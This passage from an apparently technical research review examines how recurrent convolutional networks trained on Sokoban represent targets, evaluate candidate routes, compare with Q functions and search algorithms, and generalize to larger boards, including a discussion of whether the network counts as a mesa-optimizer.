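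For example (the numbers are invented), if the extension kernels add 0.4 at the target's square, the encoded board might subtract 0.25 and the target channels 0.15, which leaves zero. The real balance probably matters, because strongly negative values at a wall spread back along a path and erase it, whereas a target has to end the path without erasing it. The positive and negative contributions at a target therefore presumably have to cancel fairly closely, unless some other signal protects the path.

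In one box-right channel, the same target has a positive effect on the squares to its left and a negative effect on its own square. The rule that boxes belong on targets is therefore at least partly encoded in the signs of the filters that build the path, rather than in a separate instruction. However, the evidence that the target stops the path comes from adding up the contributions to a gate in one example. Taufeeque and colleagues did not test whether the path would run past the target if the negative contributions were removed.

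This is also the clearest documented use of the target channels. In the example, they supply some of the stopping signal, while the filters on the picture start the paths. Whether the target channels also help start paths is unknown.

### What the entity channels contain

The eight entity channels mostly encode what is visible on the current board. A regression on the current board alone has an average correlation of 70.7% with these channels, and adding future moves raises it only to 76.7%.

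In the appendix of the path-channel paper, the text puts the board-only correlations below 20% for all channels, but the table gives 70.7% for the entity group. The table is more plausible, because a channel that marks visible targets should be predictable from the board.

The average hides large differences between channels. This table lists each channel's correlation for the full regression and paraphrases the notes Taufeeque and colleagues made while inspecting the channel. The notes are informal, and the researchers did not test most of them individually.

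| Channel | Informal description | Correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L0H6 | Targets, with boxes and the agent negative | 96.6 |
| L0H26 | The agent, with a negative sign | 75.5 |
| L1H6 | The agent, and faintly the targets | 87.5 |
| L1H10 | Targets, with boxes negative | 99.0 |
| L1H22 | Targets, with a negative sign | 63.7 |
| L1H31 | Squares above and below targets, mainly above | 56.8 |
| L2H2 | Arrangements such as the agent standing below a box on a target | 39.2 |
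| L2H7 | Boxes and targets that are still unsolved | 95.6 |

Two of these channels mostly mark the agent. L2H2 responds to a combination of objects, which a sum of separate features describes poorly, so its low correlation does not mean it holds hidden information about the plan. The regression also allows each channel only one shift relative to the board, but L1H31 needs two, one for the square above a target and one for the square below. This may explain its modest score.

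An earlier test by Taufeeque and colleagues measured how well single channels identify particular objects. One top-layer channel marked the four target squares with an F1 score of 97.8%. Another was positive on unsolved boxes and targets, with an F1 score of 92.8%, and negative on targets that already had a box, with 93.0%. The two papers number the layers differently, but their next-action channels match after adjusting for this, so the two channels described here are almost certainly L2H17 and L2H7. They give the network a map of all the targets and another of the boxes and targets still unsolved.

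These two channels may map the targets well without being used by the planner, since the same information is available from the picture at every tick. They are still a natural place to start for someone looking for a target record to edit, because they are easy to read and sit in the top layer, whose output goes to the bottom layer at the next tick.

### Channels that mix targets with the plan

Channel L2H17 does not cleanly separate targets from plans. It marks the targets almost perfectly, but Taufeeque and colleagues count it among the 59 path channels, in the group that combines several directions. Their note on it lists a weight of +0.75 for targets and −0.3 for the future positions of boxes. A researcher who edited the channel to move a target would also be editing its weaker representation of the plan.

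L1H15 mixes the plan with the goal in another way. It is a box-right channel for distant moves, but according to its note, it represents rightward pushes that end on a target. Its activation is higher near the target and especially high when a box is immediately to the target's left. If this is correct, the network represents a push towards a target differently from an identical push elsewhere. Targets do not appear in the notes on the other five box-right channels, so this applies to one channel rather than the whole plan.

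Several other notes describe similar mixtures. L0H1 has lines from boxes to targets that light up when the agent approaches the box. L0H15 tracks future box moves but is also positive around the target. L1H25 seems to mark all possible paths to targets, along with the boxes and the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues guess that it does some kind of search during the first steps of a level.

Individually, these notes are weak evidence, because many are tentative and some end in question marks. Together, they make it doubtful that the network has separate channels for the goal and for routes. They fit better with the encoder filters, which put targets and paths into the same channels from the start.

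### Why the memory reset says little about target channels

Resetting the 37 non-path channels, which include all eight entity channels, lowered the solve rate far less than resetting the path channels. The experiment tested only whether a channel needs to carry information over from earlier steps, so it doesn't show that the target channels are unimportant.

Taufeeque and colleagues let the network recompute the reset channels from the board. The reset still damages a half-built path, because the board does not show the work the network has already done on it. It does much less damage to a map of the targets, because the targets are visible in every picture and never move, so the network can fill in the map again before it is needed. L2H17, the network's best target map, was also not in the group of 37, so that test did not alter it.

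Measuring how much the network depends on a target channel would require removing the channel's contents and preventing the network from restoring them. The closest result is in the list of channel descriptions, which describes L1H10 as very important because ablating it changed 18 of 20 levels. By comparison, ablating L1H9, one of the combined path channels, made some solutions slightly longer.

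The remark leaves out how the ablation was done and what counted as a change. The agent might have failed those 18 levels or solved them by different routes. L1H10 also marks boxes with a negative sign, so ablating it removes information about boxes as well as targets. The result suggests that at least one entity channel matters a great deal, which the memory reset could not have revealed, but it does not show that the target's location enters the plan through that channel.

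### Is there a record of the next target?

A map of all the targets is different from a record of the one the agent is currently working towards. A planner that handled one target at a time would need the second kind of record, and changing it would be the simplest way to redirect the agent. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to look for it. One probe had to mark the target on which the agent would next put a box, and another had to mark the box that the agent would next move. They then edited the network with each probe and counted how often the agent's behaviour changed accordingly:

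| Probe | F1 score (%) | Average effect of edits (%) | Best-case effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Box directions, for comparison | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |

A rough calculation suggests that the moderate score for the next target is close to what a probe could achieve without any information about which target comes next. A probe that marks every empty target would mark one square correctly and three incorrectly when four targets are empty. If the agent spent equal time with four, three, two and one targets left to fill, this probe would mark 2.5 squares on average, one of them correctly. Its F1 score would be $2 \times 1 / (1 + 2.5)$, or 57%.

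The equal split overstates the imaginary probe's score. If there were always four empty targets, the score would be 40%, and there may be no next target on levels the agent never finishes. The real probe may therefore have found some information about the order. But L2H7 already separates empty targets from filled ones, so the real probe's 54.3% is not good evidence that the network singles out a current target.

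The next-box score is more convincing, because marking every box not yet on a target would give the same 57% under the same assumption. Some of the advantage may come from the agent's position, since the next box is fairly obvious when the agent is already pushing it or standing behind it.

The edits had little effect in either case. The higher best-case figures add almost no evidence of an effect, since they appear to allow three attempts. If each attempt independently succeeded 4.6% of the time, at least one of three would succeed 13.2% of the time, which matches the observed figure. For the next box, the same calculation gives 15.6%, compared with 15.1% observed.

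### No such record, or a failed search for it?

One explanation is that the network has no single "current target" variable. The known mechanism does not require one, because paths start from every target at the same time and grow in parallel. The winner-takes-all mechanism then selects a direction at a square without having to select a target. Finding where a box is going would require following its arrows to the end, which takes many steps. A linear probe cannot do this from the activations at a single square.

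On this account, the agent still fills one target before another, but the order follows from the whole plan and which box it moves first. A probe for the next target would then detect only features that correlate with it, and editing those features would not change the plan.

Alternatively, the probe may have missed an existing record, which the network could store in a nonlinear form or spread across the board. Taufeeque and colleagues also acknowledge that the edits changed only a single square, so the old plan around it may have contradicted the edits. For the agent's own moves, editing individual channels later worked much better than editing with probes, so a small effect from editing with a probe does not rule out a larger effect by another method.

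L2H6, a top-layer channel for upward box pushes, may be the missing record. According to its note, it marks the next target, but "not always". A researcher could edit this channel directly, as the later paper did for path channels, but Taufeeque and colleagues do not report trying this for targets.

The evidence favours the account in which the network has no single record of the goal, mainly because the mechanism already explains how boxes reach targets without one, and because the probe's score is close to that of a map of empty targets. The weak effect of the edits adds less support, because the surrounding plan could have overridden them under either account. Neither account explains how the network selects which box to move next.

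### Which box goes to which target

Any box may go on any target, so the picture does not specify which box goes on which target. The network has to work out the pairing, and the decoded plans sometimes show it changing the pairing. Bush and colleagues give five examples from handmade levels in which the plan first sends two boxes to the same target and then redirects one of them.

In one of these levels, the plan during the first three ticks leads both the upper-left and the lower-left box to the leftmost target. The upper-left box cannot reach any other target, so the level would become unsolvable if the lower-left box occupied that one. Over the next two ticks, the lower-left box's path changes to lead to a target at the top right. All of this happens within the first two moves of the level.

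The pairing of boxes with targets is therefore a result of the planning, not an input to it. Bush and colleagues infer the pairing from where the decoded arrows lead, and do not report a separate variable for it. They suggest that the network has learned that a box on a target prevents other boxes from using that target. Some part of the network must at least discourage two paths from ending in the same place, but the known extension and inhibition kernels do not fully explain how. The winner-takes-all mechanism resolves conflicts between directions at one square, whereas two boxes can approach the same target from different sides.

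The FAR.AI network does not always resolve such conflicts. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which it tries to put two boxes on the same target. The agent pushes one box onto the target, then removes it and pushes the other one on, and repeats this indefinitely. It gains nothing overall from these pushes and loses points at every step. They compare the loop to Sussman's anomaly, a classic problem in which a planning program that pursues subgoals one at a time undoes one while achieving the next.

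Such failures are rare, and the network usually handles dependencies between boxes. But the loop would be surprising if the network kept a fixed assignment of boxes to targets. It is easier to explain if each box has its own path and the network resolves a conflict only when the activations happen to favour a different route. This is an inference from one failure, in a different trained network from the one Bush's group studied.

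This means that even a successful edit to the target one box is heading for might lead the network to change the destinations of the other boxes. An experiment on retargeting the agent would have to follow all four boxes to tell whether the planner was using the new location.

### Does having only one kind of goal explain this?

A researcher who later tried to change the goals of an agent in Craftax, a Minecraft-like game, remarked that the Sokoban environment makes retargeting infeasible. This presumably refers to new kinds of goal, since the agent already handles new target locations on every level. Retargeting is probably infeasible because training included only one kind of goal, so keeping the goal separate from the planning had no benefit.

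The encoder filters are consistent with this reason. When every target means "put a box here", the simplest approach is to let the target's colour start and stop box paths directly. A separate slot for the type of goal would always hold the same value. FAR.AI's earlier maze network also has goals that vary in location but not in type. It can connect any two points in a maze, but *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes the range of goals it can pursue as very limited.

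However, the architecture alone could produce the same result. DRC(3,3) sends the encoded board to every gate of every layer, so information about targets doesn't have to pass through a bottleneck where a separate record might form. A network of the same design trained on several kinds of goal might still connect each one directly to the path channels. Varied training may not be enough to produce a separate goal record, since the Craftax agent trained on many kinds of task and the same researcher found no general goal-directed planner in it to retarget.

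One could separate the two explanations by training DRC(3,3) on a version of Sokoban in which a signal in the picture changes the task, for example from putting boxes on the marked squares to keeping them off. If the target filters still acted directly on the box channels and the signal changed their effect, the network would have a switch for the type of goal. If the network built a separate set of path channels for each task, training on both tasks would have produced two specialised planners instead of a general one. Neither the work on the FAR.AI network nor the work on the Bush group's network includes this comparison, so the explanation based on a single kind of goal is plausible but untested.

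### The missing target edits

None of the three papers on these networks reports editing an entity channel to show a target in a new place, or moving a target on the board partway through a level. Bush and colleagues did change levels during play, but they did so by adding and removing walls. For the entity channels, the path-channel paper reports only resetting the whole group's memory and ablating L1H10.

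Moving a target on the board would be the easier experiment. The weights suggest that the filters would start new paths around the new location at the next tick, and that the old location would no longer supply a starting signal. The old path might persist for a while because the path channels carry it forward from tick to tick. The experiment would show how quickly the network updates its plan, but it would still change only the image the network receives.

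Editing the entity channels would be a record test, and the weights suggest it would probably fail. Suppose a researcher changed L0H6, L1H10, L2H7 and L2H17 at every tick to show a target in a new place. The picture would still start paths around the old target. The edited channels might supply a stopping signal at the new location, but no documented mechanism would let them start a path there. The plan would most likely still lead to the old target, perhaps with a disturbance near the new one.

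A more informative experiment would first remove the target-sensitive part of the filters that connect the picture to the path channels, and leave the filters for the entity channels intact. If the agent could still plan routes to targets, the path channels must be getting the target locations from the entity channels or from other channels that receive the picture. The researcher could then edit the entity channels without the path channels also receiving conflicting target locations directly from the picture. If the agent could no longer plan at all, that would be evidence that the direct filters are essential and that the network has no separate record of the targets that could replace them.

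## Does the agent evaluate plans, and by what standard?

Several paths can be active in the network at once. Researchers disagree about whether the network evaluates them by working out where they lead and keeping the best one. Bush and colleagues conclude that it evaluates and revises plans through something like a parallel search from both ends. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that it does not search explicitly. Their later path-channel paper argues from the weights that a path's strength serves as its value. If the network does evaluate its plans, the standard it uses is a natural place to look for a goal.

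Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Bush and colleagues call a search algorithm explicit if people wrote it by hand, so they also list DRC among the agents without an explicit search algorithm. Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search requires competing plans, but it allows the agent to evaluate them with rules of thumb instead of exact future positions. A network that developed one plan at a time and dropped it at a dead end would not meet that definition, but it could meet Bush and colleagues' definition of planning.

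### Plans that change when they would fail

The main evidence that the agent evaluates plans comes from five handmade levels in which the decoded plan starts out unworkable and then changes. In one, the plan after the first tick sends a box to the central target by a short route down a corridor. The box would block the corridor, so the player could not get to the box's left side to push it right, or reach another box and target. Within two moves, the plan changes to a longer route that avoids the corridor. In the other four levels, the first plan includes a push that the player cannot make, usually because the player cannot get behind the box.

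These examples show that the network corrects some bad plans, but not that it compares the old plan with the new one. They are the most convincing examples of evaluation, but also among the hardest to explain from the weights. The known mechanisms do not fully explain the corrections. Negative signals from walls can erase a path that runs into a wall, but the problem here is where the player can stand.

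Bush and colleagues also varied the length of the corridor in levels where filling the nearest target blocks the way to a distant box. They made 80 levels for each length and counted the thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of them. It needed none for corridors of 2 squares, one for 6, two for 10 and three for 14. Every four extra squares required about one more thinking step, or three ticks, so the relevant path seems to grow by a little over one square per tick. The decoded plans are consistent with this. A path grows back from the distant box, and when it reaches the corridor's mouth, the plan for the near box changes from filling the target to moving out of the way.

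This is good evidence that the consequences of a move can affect whether the agent makes it, but weaker evidence that the agent compares whole plans, since one growing path that disrupts another would produce the same pattern.

Bush and colleagues infer from where the plans lead that the network searches for feasible routes from boxes to targets. This describes what acceptable plans have in common, but it doesn't show that the network stores this description or uses it as a standard to check plans against.

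### The value probe

Taufeeque and colleagues had two reasons to doubt that the network searches. They did not find a separate value for each plan, and the thinking time the network needed correlated only weakly with the work done by A\*. They said their other results fit both search and the gradual refinement of a plan.

The failure to find plan values is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the probes predicted value very well. Taufeeque and colleagues trained them to predict the network's value output. The results, which vary by layer, are given as $R^2$, the share of the variation in that output that a probe explains:

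| What the probe receives | $R^2$ (%) |
|---|---|
| Activations at every square | 97.7–99.7 |
| Activations averaged over the board | 95.2–99.5 |
| Activations at one square | 41.0–79.2 |

Taufeeque and colleagues think the first two probes indirectly count the squares that the agent will step on. Suppose a channel is 1 at each of $N$ such squares and 0 elsewhere. On a board of 100 squares, its average is $N/100$, and multiplying this by −10 gives $-0.1N$, which is the total step penalty if the agent steps on each square once.

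Taufeeque and colleagues visually checked the single-square probe's predictions across the board to see whether different plans had different values, and found no such pattern. But they had trained the probe to predict the value of the whole position, which is the same for every square of a given board, so it is poorly suited to finding different values for two competing routes.

The network also cannot use the value output to rank plans, because it computes that output after the last tick and does not feed it back into the recurrent layers. If the network ranks plans, it uses some other quantity, which this probe was not trained to predict. A better test would take positions with two open routes, force the agent along each in turn, and train a probe to predict the resulting reward from the activations along that route.

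In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the decoded plan change from one route to another, but did not find two plans present at the same time or a mechanism for choosing between them. Their later path-channel paper reports both, in the level where two routes are active together until mutual inhibition leaves only one. By their definition of search, the remaining question is whether the network evaluates the predicted outcome of each route before one is eliminated.

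### How the network compares with a search algorithm

Taufeeque and colleagues list four parts that a search algorithm needs and argue that the network has something corresponding to each. The comparison works better for some parts than for others:

| Part | In an A\* solver for Sokoban | Closest match in the network | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Positions of the player and all the boxes | Squares along each box's path | No joint record of where all the boxes would be |
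| Transition model | The position that each move leads to | Extension kernels and stopping signals | Early plans can include impossible pushes |
| Heuristic | A rule for which position to explore next | A preference for straight lines and for growth towards boxes and targets | Many paths grow at once, so nothing has to be next |
| Value function | The length of a finished solution | The strength of a path's activations | Strength is not measured in steps or reward |

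The missing joint state is probably the most serious difference. When A\* considers pushing one box, it works out the new position of the whole board, so it can immediately check whether another box's route is now blocked. The network processes each box separately, so it can build two conflicting paths and has to resolve the conflict afterwards.

The entry on impossible pushes is based on levels from Bush and colleagues, who studied a different trained network. Those levels suggest that the paths at first follow the rules for how a box moves without fully accounting for where the player must stand.

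Value also takes a different form in the network. A\* compares the lengths of finished paths, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, combines estimates from many lines of play, so both can compare options using a single number for each. In the network, a path has many activations, one or more for every square, and each layer has its own version. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the path's overall value as the equilibrium that these activations reach as they strengthen and weaken one another.

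### Why path strength resembles a value

In reinforcement learning, a Q function gives the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, that an agent can expect after taking a particular action. For a single box on square $x$ that the player pushes in direction $a$, it satisfies

$$Q(x,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x+a,\,a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $x+a$ is the square where the box arrives, and $a'$ is the direction of the next push. This leaves out the steps that the player needs to walk between pushes. The value of a push therefore depends on the best push that can follow it.

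The path channels do something similar. If $h_a(x)$ is the strength of the path in direction $a$ at square $x$, a simplified version of the update is

$$h_a(x) \leftarrow b_a(x) + w\,h_a(x+a) + w\,h_a(x-a) + \text{turns} - \text{inhibition}.$$

Here $b_a(x)$ is the input from the board, and $w$ is the weight of a straight extension kernel. The term $w\,h_a(x+a)$ passes information back from the next square on the path, as the Q function does. If the next square is a dead end with a negative activation, the activation for going towards it becomes weaker. The competition between directions then favours the path with the stronger activation. The earlier experiment on dead ends confirms that these negative values affect which plan the agent keeps.

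However, the term $w\,h_a(x-a)$ has no counterpart in the Q function. This term strengthens a push because a path leads up to it, although how a box reached a square doesn't affect the reward available from there. The update also adds its inputs instead of taking the value of the best next push, and it has no step penalty.

The five-square corridor from the earlier toy model shows the difference. Suppose it is the only box in the level. Under FAR.AI's rewards, the last push, from square E, earns 1 + 10 − 0.1 = 10.9 points. With the training discount, the Q values are:

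| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q value of pushing right | 9.27 | 9.66 | 10.06 | 10.47 | 10.90 |
| Path strength in the toy model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Q values vary with distance from the reward, while the finished path is equally strong everywhere. The toy model's weights are invented, so this illustrates the difference but doesn't measure it in the real network. The real network prefers down over right when two routes are equally good, which is direct evidence that strength does not always track reward.

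Taufeeque and colleagues softened this claim as they revised the paper. In the June 2025 version, which has "value function" in its title, they treat the path activations as analogous to one. In the version published at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, which has the new title, they say only that the activations are similar to a Q function in some ways and that the comparison has limits. The newer wording fits the evidence better, but they still refer to a "learned value function" when they discuss whether the network optimises for a goal.

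### Why the shorter route usually wins

The agent usually takes short routes, which might suggest that it subtracts a cost for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on the level where they started the network with two partly filled routes from one box to the same target. They changed how many squares were missing from each route:

| Missing from the 13-square route | Missing from the 7-square route | Route the network kept |
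|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13 squares |
| 3 | 2 | 7 squares |

A planner that applied the training penalty to each step would choose the 7-square route both times. The longer route needs six more pushes, which add at least 0.6 points of penalty and delay the finishing bonus.

The timing of path growth explains the switch. If $g$ is the number of squares still missing and paths grow by $v$ squares per tick, a route connects after roughly $g/v$ ticks. In ordinary play, the network has to fill the whole route, so $g$ depends on the route's length, and the shorter route tends to connect first and then suppress its rivals. By filling in most of both routes beforehand, the researchers separated a route's length from its connection time and found that the network's choice followed connection time.

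In this level, the preference for short routes comes from how the kernels extend paths, not from a stored step cost. Taufeeque and colleagues also write that the strength of the path channels doesn't capture plan length at all, and that the choice depends on which path connects first. This is incomplete, because in their own result with equal gaps, both routes reached the target and the longer one won by arriving with a higher activation, which they attribute to the straight extension kernels. On boards much larger than those used in training, paths also fade as they grow, so strength can depend on length.

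The experiment used one handmade level, and the network would not normally start with two nearly finished routes. The result shows that the network *can* prefer a longer route, but not how often it does so in ordinary play.

Bush and colleagues found a similar effect in their network when they removed a wall partway through a level, which opened a shorter route. The decoded plan switched to the new route in three of their five examples and stayed the same in the other two. They suggest the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for others. If a finished path suppresses new ones, this would happen without any separate marker for completion.

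Plan length seems to affect the network's value output, which can be predicted by counting the planned squares. The network can therefore estimate how long a plan will take without using that estimate to choose between routes.

### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their network is a mesa-optimizer, which they define as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. They say no examples existed when Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), and that their network settles whether such agents can exist. They cite the network's planning process and its "learned value function" as evidence.

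Hubinger and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which an optimizer searches through a set of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score highly on an objective that the system represents explicitly. Something that reliably achieves a result without such a search is not an optimizer. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer produced by another optimizer, such as a training process.

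DRC(3,3) builds candidate routes, removes some that fail and selects among the rest, and its actions depend on the result. The network compares routes to at least a limited extent, but whether this counts as search under the stricter definition depends on how much comparison one requires.

An explicit objective is harder to find. Path strength is a score in the sense that the stronger path wins, but it comes from the filters that start paths at boxes and targets, the kernels that extend them and the negative signals that stop them. The network does not apply a separate standard to a finished plan. The goal of "boxes on targets" therefore seems implicit in these weights, since a definition of "explicit" that included them would leave little to call implicit.

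A system can also select among plans without maximising a utility function, which ranks outcomes by desirability. In the two-path experiment, the network kept whichever route became dominant, even when the other was clearly better by the training reward. This is closer to taking the first workable plan than to finding the best one. The commenters who doubted Wentworth's proposal expected trained systems to rely on shortcuts fitted to their one goal, and the race between paths looks like such a shortcut. It favours short routes on ordinary levels without computing the penalty for each step.

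The claim therefore holds under Taufeeque and colleagues' broad definition, but they have not established it under Hubinger's. They identify a difference between the training reward and the standard the network uses to choose routes, which is the kind of mismatch that makes mesa-optimizers a concern in AI alignment. They call this difference benign, which seems right for ordinary levels, where omitting the step penalty rarely changes the agent's destination.

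### When the plan and its value are the same numbers

A conventional planner scores each candidate plan $p$ with a separate rule $U$ and picks the plan with the highest $U(p)$. A programmer can replace $U$ without changing how the planner generates plans. In DRC(3,3), the same activation represents a push and helps determine whether that push stays in the plan. Raising the activation makes the network favour a route containing that push by adding part of the route to the plan, not by changing what kind of outcome the network prefers.

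The shared activations do not by themselves rule out a replaceable goal. A program that fills in a table of Q values also stores its plan and values together, because its plan is to take the action with the highest value at each step. Its goal is still easy to change because the reward $r$ is a separate term in the equation. A programmer can change the rewards and rerun the same calculation to get a plan for the new goal.

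The network's closest candidate for the role of $r$ is the board's input $b_a(x)$, through which the target-sensitive filters start paths. The extension kernels mostly encode how boxes move, which would be the same under another goal. But the board's input already specifies pushes in particular directions, and the signals that end a path at a target are fitted to the same task. Giving the network a new kind of goal would require changing these filters together, so that paths start and stop in the right places. These experiments did not test whether the extension kernels would then build good routes.

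## How far does the planner work on levels unlike those it was trained on?

DRC(3,3) applies the same filters at every square, so the way it starts and extends a path should not depend on a particular kind of board. Both research groups tested their networks on boards that never occurred in training. The networks still planned sensible routes with extra boxes, new walls or no player. One also played on larger grids, but it failed when the routes became too long.

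### Missing players, extra boxes and changing walls

Bush and colleagues made four kinds of unusual board, with five examples of each, and decoded the planned box pushes over the first six moves:

- *No player.* The board has boxes and targets but no player, so nothing can ever move. The network still planned routes from boxes to targets.
- *Extra boxes and targets.* The board has five or six of each instead of four. The plans again connected boxes with targets.
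- *A new wall.* After the first move, a wall appears on an obvious route from a box to a target. In all five examples, the plan changed to a route around it.
- *A missing wall.* These are the boards described earlier, on which the network adopted the newly opened shorter route in three of the five examples.

In the last group, when the wall disappears may matter. The plan changed in both examples where the wall disappeared after the first move and in one of the two where it disappeared after the second. The plan did not change in the one example where the wall disappeared after the third move. This fits the idea that a finished path suppresses new ones, but five examples are too few to establish a pattern.

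Bush and colleagues argue that a search for routes between boxes and targets would run on any board that contains both, and they take the network's behavior on boards without a player as evidence of such a search. However, on some of these boards the network formed a plan and then, many steps later, represented none. They have no explanation for this, and it is not obvious why such a search would drop a route it had already found.

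All of this evidence is qualitative. The levels are handmade and the decoded plans come without success rates, so they show that the network can plan on such boards but not how reliably. For extra boxes, there is also behavioural evidence. Guez's group had found that agents trained with four boxes could solve levels with more.

### A new output layer for larger boards

The recurrent layers of the FAR.AI network can run on a board of any size, but the dense layer after them has a fixed set of weights for a 10×10 board.

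Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the dense layer with something much simpler. They trained four linear probes on the top layer, one for each move, to predict at every square whether the agent's next move would be up, down, left or right. They then combined each probe's outputs over the whole board into one score per move:

$$\text{score}_a = 1.21\,\text{mean}_a - 0.06\,\text{max}_a + 0.21\,\text{pos}_a + b_a.$$

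For move $a$, $\text{mean}_a$ and $\text{max}_a$ are the average and highest probe outputs on the board, $\text{pos}_a$ is the share of squares where the output is positive, and $b_a$ is a constant. The agent makes the move with the highest score. The score can be computed for a board of any size.

The replacement has 135 parameters, compared with about 0.8 million in the original layer. It can be this small because the network has already chosen the move and copied it across the whole board in its next-action channels.

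The researchers fitted the weights in the formula on 3,000 Boxoban levels so that the new scores would reproduce the original layer's choices. The moves matched 83% of the time on the training data and 77.9% on medium validation levels. Most of the mismatches must be harmless, such as taking a different route to the same box. If each one ruined the solution and they were independent, the agent would complete fewer than one in a thousand thirty-move solutions, and it does far better than that. Other mismatches probably do lose levels, since a single push can make a level unsolvable. In that case, the results on larger boards underestimate what the recurrent layers can plan.

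The same replacement would not be enough for the network that Bush and colleagues describe. In its version of pool-and-inject, the shortcut produces separate values for each square of an 8×8 board, so the recurrent part also has a fixed size.

### Results on larger boards

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the modified network, without further training, on levels from a public archive that Borgar Porsteinsson compiled. People designed many of these levels as puzzles, so they differ from Boxoban levels in style as well as size.

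| Size of level | Levels | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides above 10 | 484 | 64 | 13% |
| One side above 10 | 203 | 38 | 19% |
| Within 10×10 | 486 | 221 | 45% |

The largest solved levels cover 378 squares, nearly four times the area of a training board. But the network failed more than half of the levels that fit on a training board, so size cannot be the only reason it fails.

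The results for individual collections suggest that difficulty matters at least as much as size. Three collections, *Sokoban Jr. 1*, *Sokoban Jr. 2* and *Simple sokoban*, contain 110 of the levels with both sides above 10. With the best number of thinking steps for each collection, the network solved 61 of these, but only 6 of the roughly 370 such levels in all the other collections. Scores were generally higher on collections that people find easier. The network solved 87% of one collection made for children, but none of the 40 levels in *Nabokosmos*, even though each of those has at least one side of 10 or less.

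Extra thinking time helped only a little. The researchers tried between 2 and 128 thinking steps and report that most level collections benefited from two to four steps but not from more. In their table, however, several collections had their best result at 16 steps and one at 64. One large level needed 128 steps.

### Paths that fade with distance

To find the limits of the modified network, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level that is easy for a person and can be made any length. The boxes start on the left, the targets are on the right, and the only route between them zigzags through a series of vertical lanes, with no difficult choices along the way. The network solved every size up to 15×15, which has five lanes, but failed from 16×16 upwards, where it pushed boxes through some lanes but could not find the rest of the route.

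More thinking steps did not help, which is informative. If paths simply grew too slowly, extra ticks would eventually complete them.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a better explanation in the later study of the weights. They looked at the box channels on a 40×40 version of the level they had used to study backtracking, which the original network solves at 20×20 but not at 30×30 or 40×40. On the 40×40 board, the activation weakened as the path grew, and the plan could not extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, so its extension kernels had never needed to carry a signal much further.

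A simplified calculation shows why distance matters. Suppose each new square on a path gets 0.8 times the activation of the one before it, with no contribution from the kernels that work in the opposite direction. After $n$ squares, the activation is $0.8^n$ of its original strength, so it falls to about 11% after 10 squares and 4% after 15. Giving the network more time does not change these numbers. The value of 0.8 is invented, but with any value below 1, the activation becomes very weak over a long enough path.

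### Strengthening the recurrent weights

Taufeeque and colleagues tried a fix suggested by this explanation. They multiplied the recurrent filters in all three layers by 1.2, without retraining the network. These filters bring in each layer's own previous output and the output of the layer below. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25×25 and the backtracking level up to 40×40.

In the simplified calculation, multiplying 0.8 by 1.2 gives 0.96, so the activation takes about 56 squares to fall to a tenth of its strength, instead of about 10. The activation still fades eventually, as it did in the real network, which failed again on much larger levels.

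A factor of 1.4 would raise 0.8 to 1.12, so the activation would grow along both right and wrong paths until the gates limited it. When the researchers used this factor on the 40×40 backtracking level, the plan got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack, while activations elsewhere on the board changed rapidly and unpredictably. According to the paper's main text, a factor of 1.4 solved a 40×40 level, but according to the detailed account in the appendix, 1.2 solved it and 1.4 failed. The appendix is more convincing because it includes pictures of both cases.

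Strengthening the signal removed these failures, which is good evidence that fading caused them. It is less clear which filters matter most. Scaling every weight in the network worked less well, and so did scaling only the kernels of the path channels, so the recurrent filters of the other channels seem to contribute too. This is perhaps because the signals that extend a path must stay in balance with those that stop it. The tests cover only two level designs, so they do not show that the repair would help with the harder puzzles in Porsteinsson's archive.

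### The task was always the same

The Sokoban tests changed the number of boxes and targets, the size of the board, and whether there was a player. The planner evidently generalizes across these changes, within the limits set by path length and difficulty. But no test changed the role of a target as a place to put a box.

Testing the planner on unfamiliar levels is a more demanding form of the picture test. The results rule out a network that works only with four targets or only on a 10×10 grid, but a network with the goal built into its filters would also pass. On boards without a player, the network planned box routes that could never earn a reward. We would expect this if boxes and targets start paths automatically, but also from a general planner whose goal was still "boxes on targets".

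Scaling the weights doesn't distinguish between these possibilities either, because it changes how far a path can reach but not the filters that determine where paths start and end.

### Do other networks plan in the same way?

Both groups also trained networks of other designs on Sokoban. Many of the same findings appeared, although the evidence is thinner:

| Network | Readable plan? | Do edits to the plan change behaviour? | How does the plan improve? |
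|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1), FAR.AI | Yes, but weaker for distant moves | No test reported | With extra thinking steps |
| DRC(1,9), Bush and colleagues | Yes | Yes | With extra thinking steps |
| DRC(9,1), Bush and colleagues | Yes, in the later layers | Yes | With extra thinking steps |
| ResNet, FAR.AI | Yes | No test reported | From layer to layer |
| ResNet, Bush and colleagues | Yes | Yes | From layer to layer |

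Taufeeque and colleagues' box-direction probe for DRC(1,1) had an F1 score of 72.3% on medium levels. They conclude that all their main findings about plans also hold for DRC(1,1), including that the plan causes the agent's moves, but their evidence for this is probe scores and behaviour rather than edits.

Like DRC(3,3), the other two DRC networks have nine layers of computation per move, but DRC(1,9) runs one layer nine times and DRC(9,1) runs nine layers once. Bush and colleagues found that, after 100 million training steps, DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels and DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%. With five thinking steps, DRC(1,9) solved an additional 0.8% of medium levels and DRC(9,1) an additional 5.3%. Repeating a single layer therefore seems to be enough to produce a readable plan, but the network plays better when it has different layers.

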